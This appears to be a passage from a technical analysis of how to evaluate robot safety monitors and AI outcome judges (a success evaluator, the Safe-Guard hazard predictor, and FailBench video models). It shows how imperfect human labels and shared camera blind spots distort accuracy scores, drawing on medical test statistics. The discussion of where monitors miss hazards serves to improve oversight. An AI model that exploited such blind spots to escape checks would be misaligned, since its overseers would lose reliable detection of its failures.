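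Wang and colleagues tested the evaluator at 90 checkpoints from three robots. Thirty came after a successful completion, 30 during a task and 30 after a failure from which the robot had not recovered. Two annotators labelled each checkpoint separately and resolved their differences by replay and discussion. The evaluator was right at 84 checkpoints (93.3%). At the other six, it wrongly classified two failures and four unfinished actions as successes.

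The annotators again had much more information than the evaluator. They labelled each checkpoint from the complete recording, so they could see that the robot kept working after a mid-task checkpoint. The evaluator saw only the current camera views and a description of the expected result. Its four errors on unfinished actions may therefore be due as much to the missing context as to its judgment.

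The test found only false successes, which is worrying for a safety check because a robot that mistakes a failed placement for a success goes on to the next step. Two misses in 30 failures are also compatible with a true miss rate from about 2% to 21%. Wang and colleagues calculate that, if each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, an evaluator with 93% accuracy and up to five attempts per step would raise the success rate of a five-step task from 33% to 91%. Their calculation treats false successes and false failures as equally likely, although the test found no false failures. It also treats the human labels as correct, and there was no sensor or simulator record to check them against.

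### How an imperfect reference distorts a score

Even fairly good human labels can make a predictor look far worse than it is when hazards are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 chunks are hazardous, and viewers catch 90% of the hazards but wrongly flag 2% of the safe chunks. They would flag 180 of the 200 hazardous chunks and 196 safe ones, so more than half of the chunks they flagged would be safe.

One version of Safe-Guard has a detection rate of 92.5% and a false alarm rate of 8.1%. If a predictor with these true rates makes errors independently of the viewers, it raises an alarm on about 166.5 of the 180 real hazards and 15.9 of the 196 safe chunks that the viewers labeled hazardous. Scored against the viewers' labels, it appears to detect 182.4 of 376 hazards, or about 49%.

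The general formula is

apparent detection rate = [πDD_v + (1 − π)FF_v] / [πD_v + (1 − π)F_v],

where π is the share of hazardous chunks, D and F are the predictor's true detection and false alarm rates, and D_v and F_v are those of the viewers. The top of the fraction is the share of chunks that both flag, and the bottom is the share that the viewers flag.

A perfect predictor (D = 1, F = 0) would have an apparent detection rate of 180/376, or about 48%. This is slightly below the flawed predictor's rate, because the flawed predictor's false alarms sometimes coincide with the viewers' mistakes. The apparent false alarm rates would still distinguish the two, at 8.3% for the flawed predictor and 0.2% for the perfect one.

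The distortion is much smaller when hazards are common. If 45% of the chunks were hazardous, as in Safe-Guard's blind test set, the predictor's apparent detection rate against the same viewers' labels would be 90%. The same predictor might therefore score well against these viewers' labels on a balanced test set and badly in ordinary operation.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. In a worked example in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, 10% of cases are positive, and the reference misclassifies 10% of the positive cases and 10% of the negative cases. A classifier that actually detects 80% of the positive cases appears to detect 50% when it is scored against this reference.

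If the viewers' error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives formulas for doing this with medical tests. In the present notation, let m be the share of chunks that the viewers flag, q the share that the predictor flags and j the share that both flag. Then

D = (j − F_v · q) / (m − F_v).

In the example, m = 0.0376, q = 0.0979 and j = 0.01824, and the formula recovers the true detection rate of 92.5%. But the result depends heavily on F_v, the share of safe chunks that viewers wrongly flag. If an analyst estimated F_v at 1% when it was really 2%, the formula would give a detection rate of about 63%, and an estimate of 2.5% would give an impossible 125%. When hazards are rare, measuring F_v precisely enough requires thousands of safe cases with known outcomes.

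### Shared blind spots

The calculation so far assumes that the predictor and the viewers make unrelated mistakes. If they rely on the same cameras, they will often make the same mistakes, and the predictor's score can be too high. Suppose 30% of hazards happen behind the arm, out of view of every camera, and the predictor and the viewers each catch 95% of the visible hazards and none of the hidden ones. Each then has a true detection rate of 66.5%. But if the viewers flag no safe cases by mistake, the predictor appears to detect 95% of the hazards, because the reference leaves out the hidden ones.

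*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a similar constructed example with two medical tests. The reference test detects only half of the cases but has no false positives. The new test detects 80%. If the two tests' errors are independent, comparing the new test with the reference gives the correct 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people who have the disease, the new test appears to detect 96%.

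A predictor may detect some hazards that human viewers miss, because it also receives the commands and the arm's joint positions. But if it was trained on the viewers' labels, the hazards they missed were labeled safe, and it will tend to classify them as safe too. Training on simulator records avoids that problem, but the predictor is then not trained to detect harms that the simulator's rules omit, and Safe-Guard's 94.7% agreement does not reflect those harms.

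The FailBench results of Navasardyan and colleagues indicate how much video judges' errors overlap. The two best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, each misjudged about a quarter of the clips. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6% of clips, but the published overlap implies that both are wrong on about 11%. Excluding two models that call almost everything a failure, the other eleven all misjudged the same 59 clips. Some of these clips may not show the outcome, and others may be mislabelled, so they would be good clips for a second panel to review first.

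Combining judges that see the same footage helps only a little. A majority vote of the three best models raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.78, but it scored only 0.55 on the assembly clips, where success depends on contact.

Statistical corrections don't remove the problem. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports simulations of tests with related errors, in which all the correction methods tried performed poorly, as expected, because they assume independence. Analysts also can't assume that the two biases cancel out. False flags by viewers lower the apparent detection rate and shared misses raise it, but the comparison doesn't measure the quantities that determine the size of each effect.

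Even the full eight-way table isn't enough by itself to estimate each judge's accuracy. It provides seven independent numbers, since the eight shares must add up to 100%. If the three judges made independent errors, there would also be seven unknowns: the hazard rate, plus a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each judge. An analyst could then estimate all seven without knowing the truth about any episode. But each pair of judges may share errors on hazardous episodes and on safe ones, which adds six unknowns. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the same limit for three medical test results, where the analyst has to assume something more, such as that some of the errors are independent.

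A developer can replace some of those assumptions with measurements from a sensor that has different blind spots, such as a force sensor in the wrist or a temporary camera behind the arm. The extra sensor can run in just a sample of episodes, but the sample has to include some that the predictor, the human viewer and the recorded outcome all marked as safe, because any hazard that all three missed will be in those episodes.
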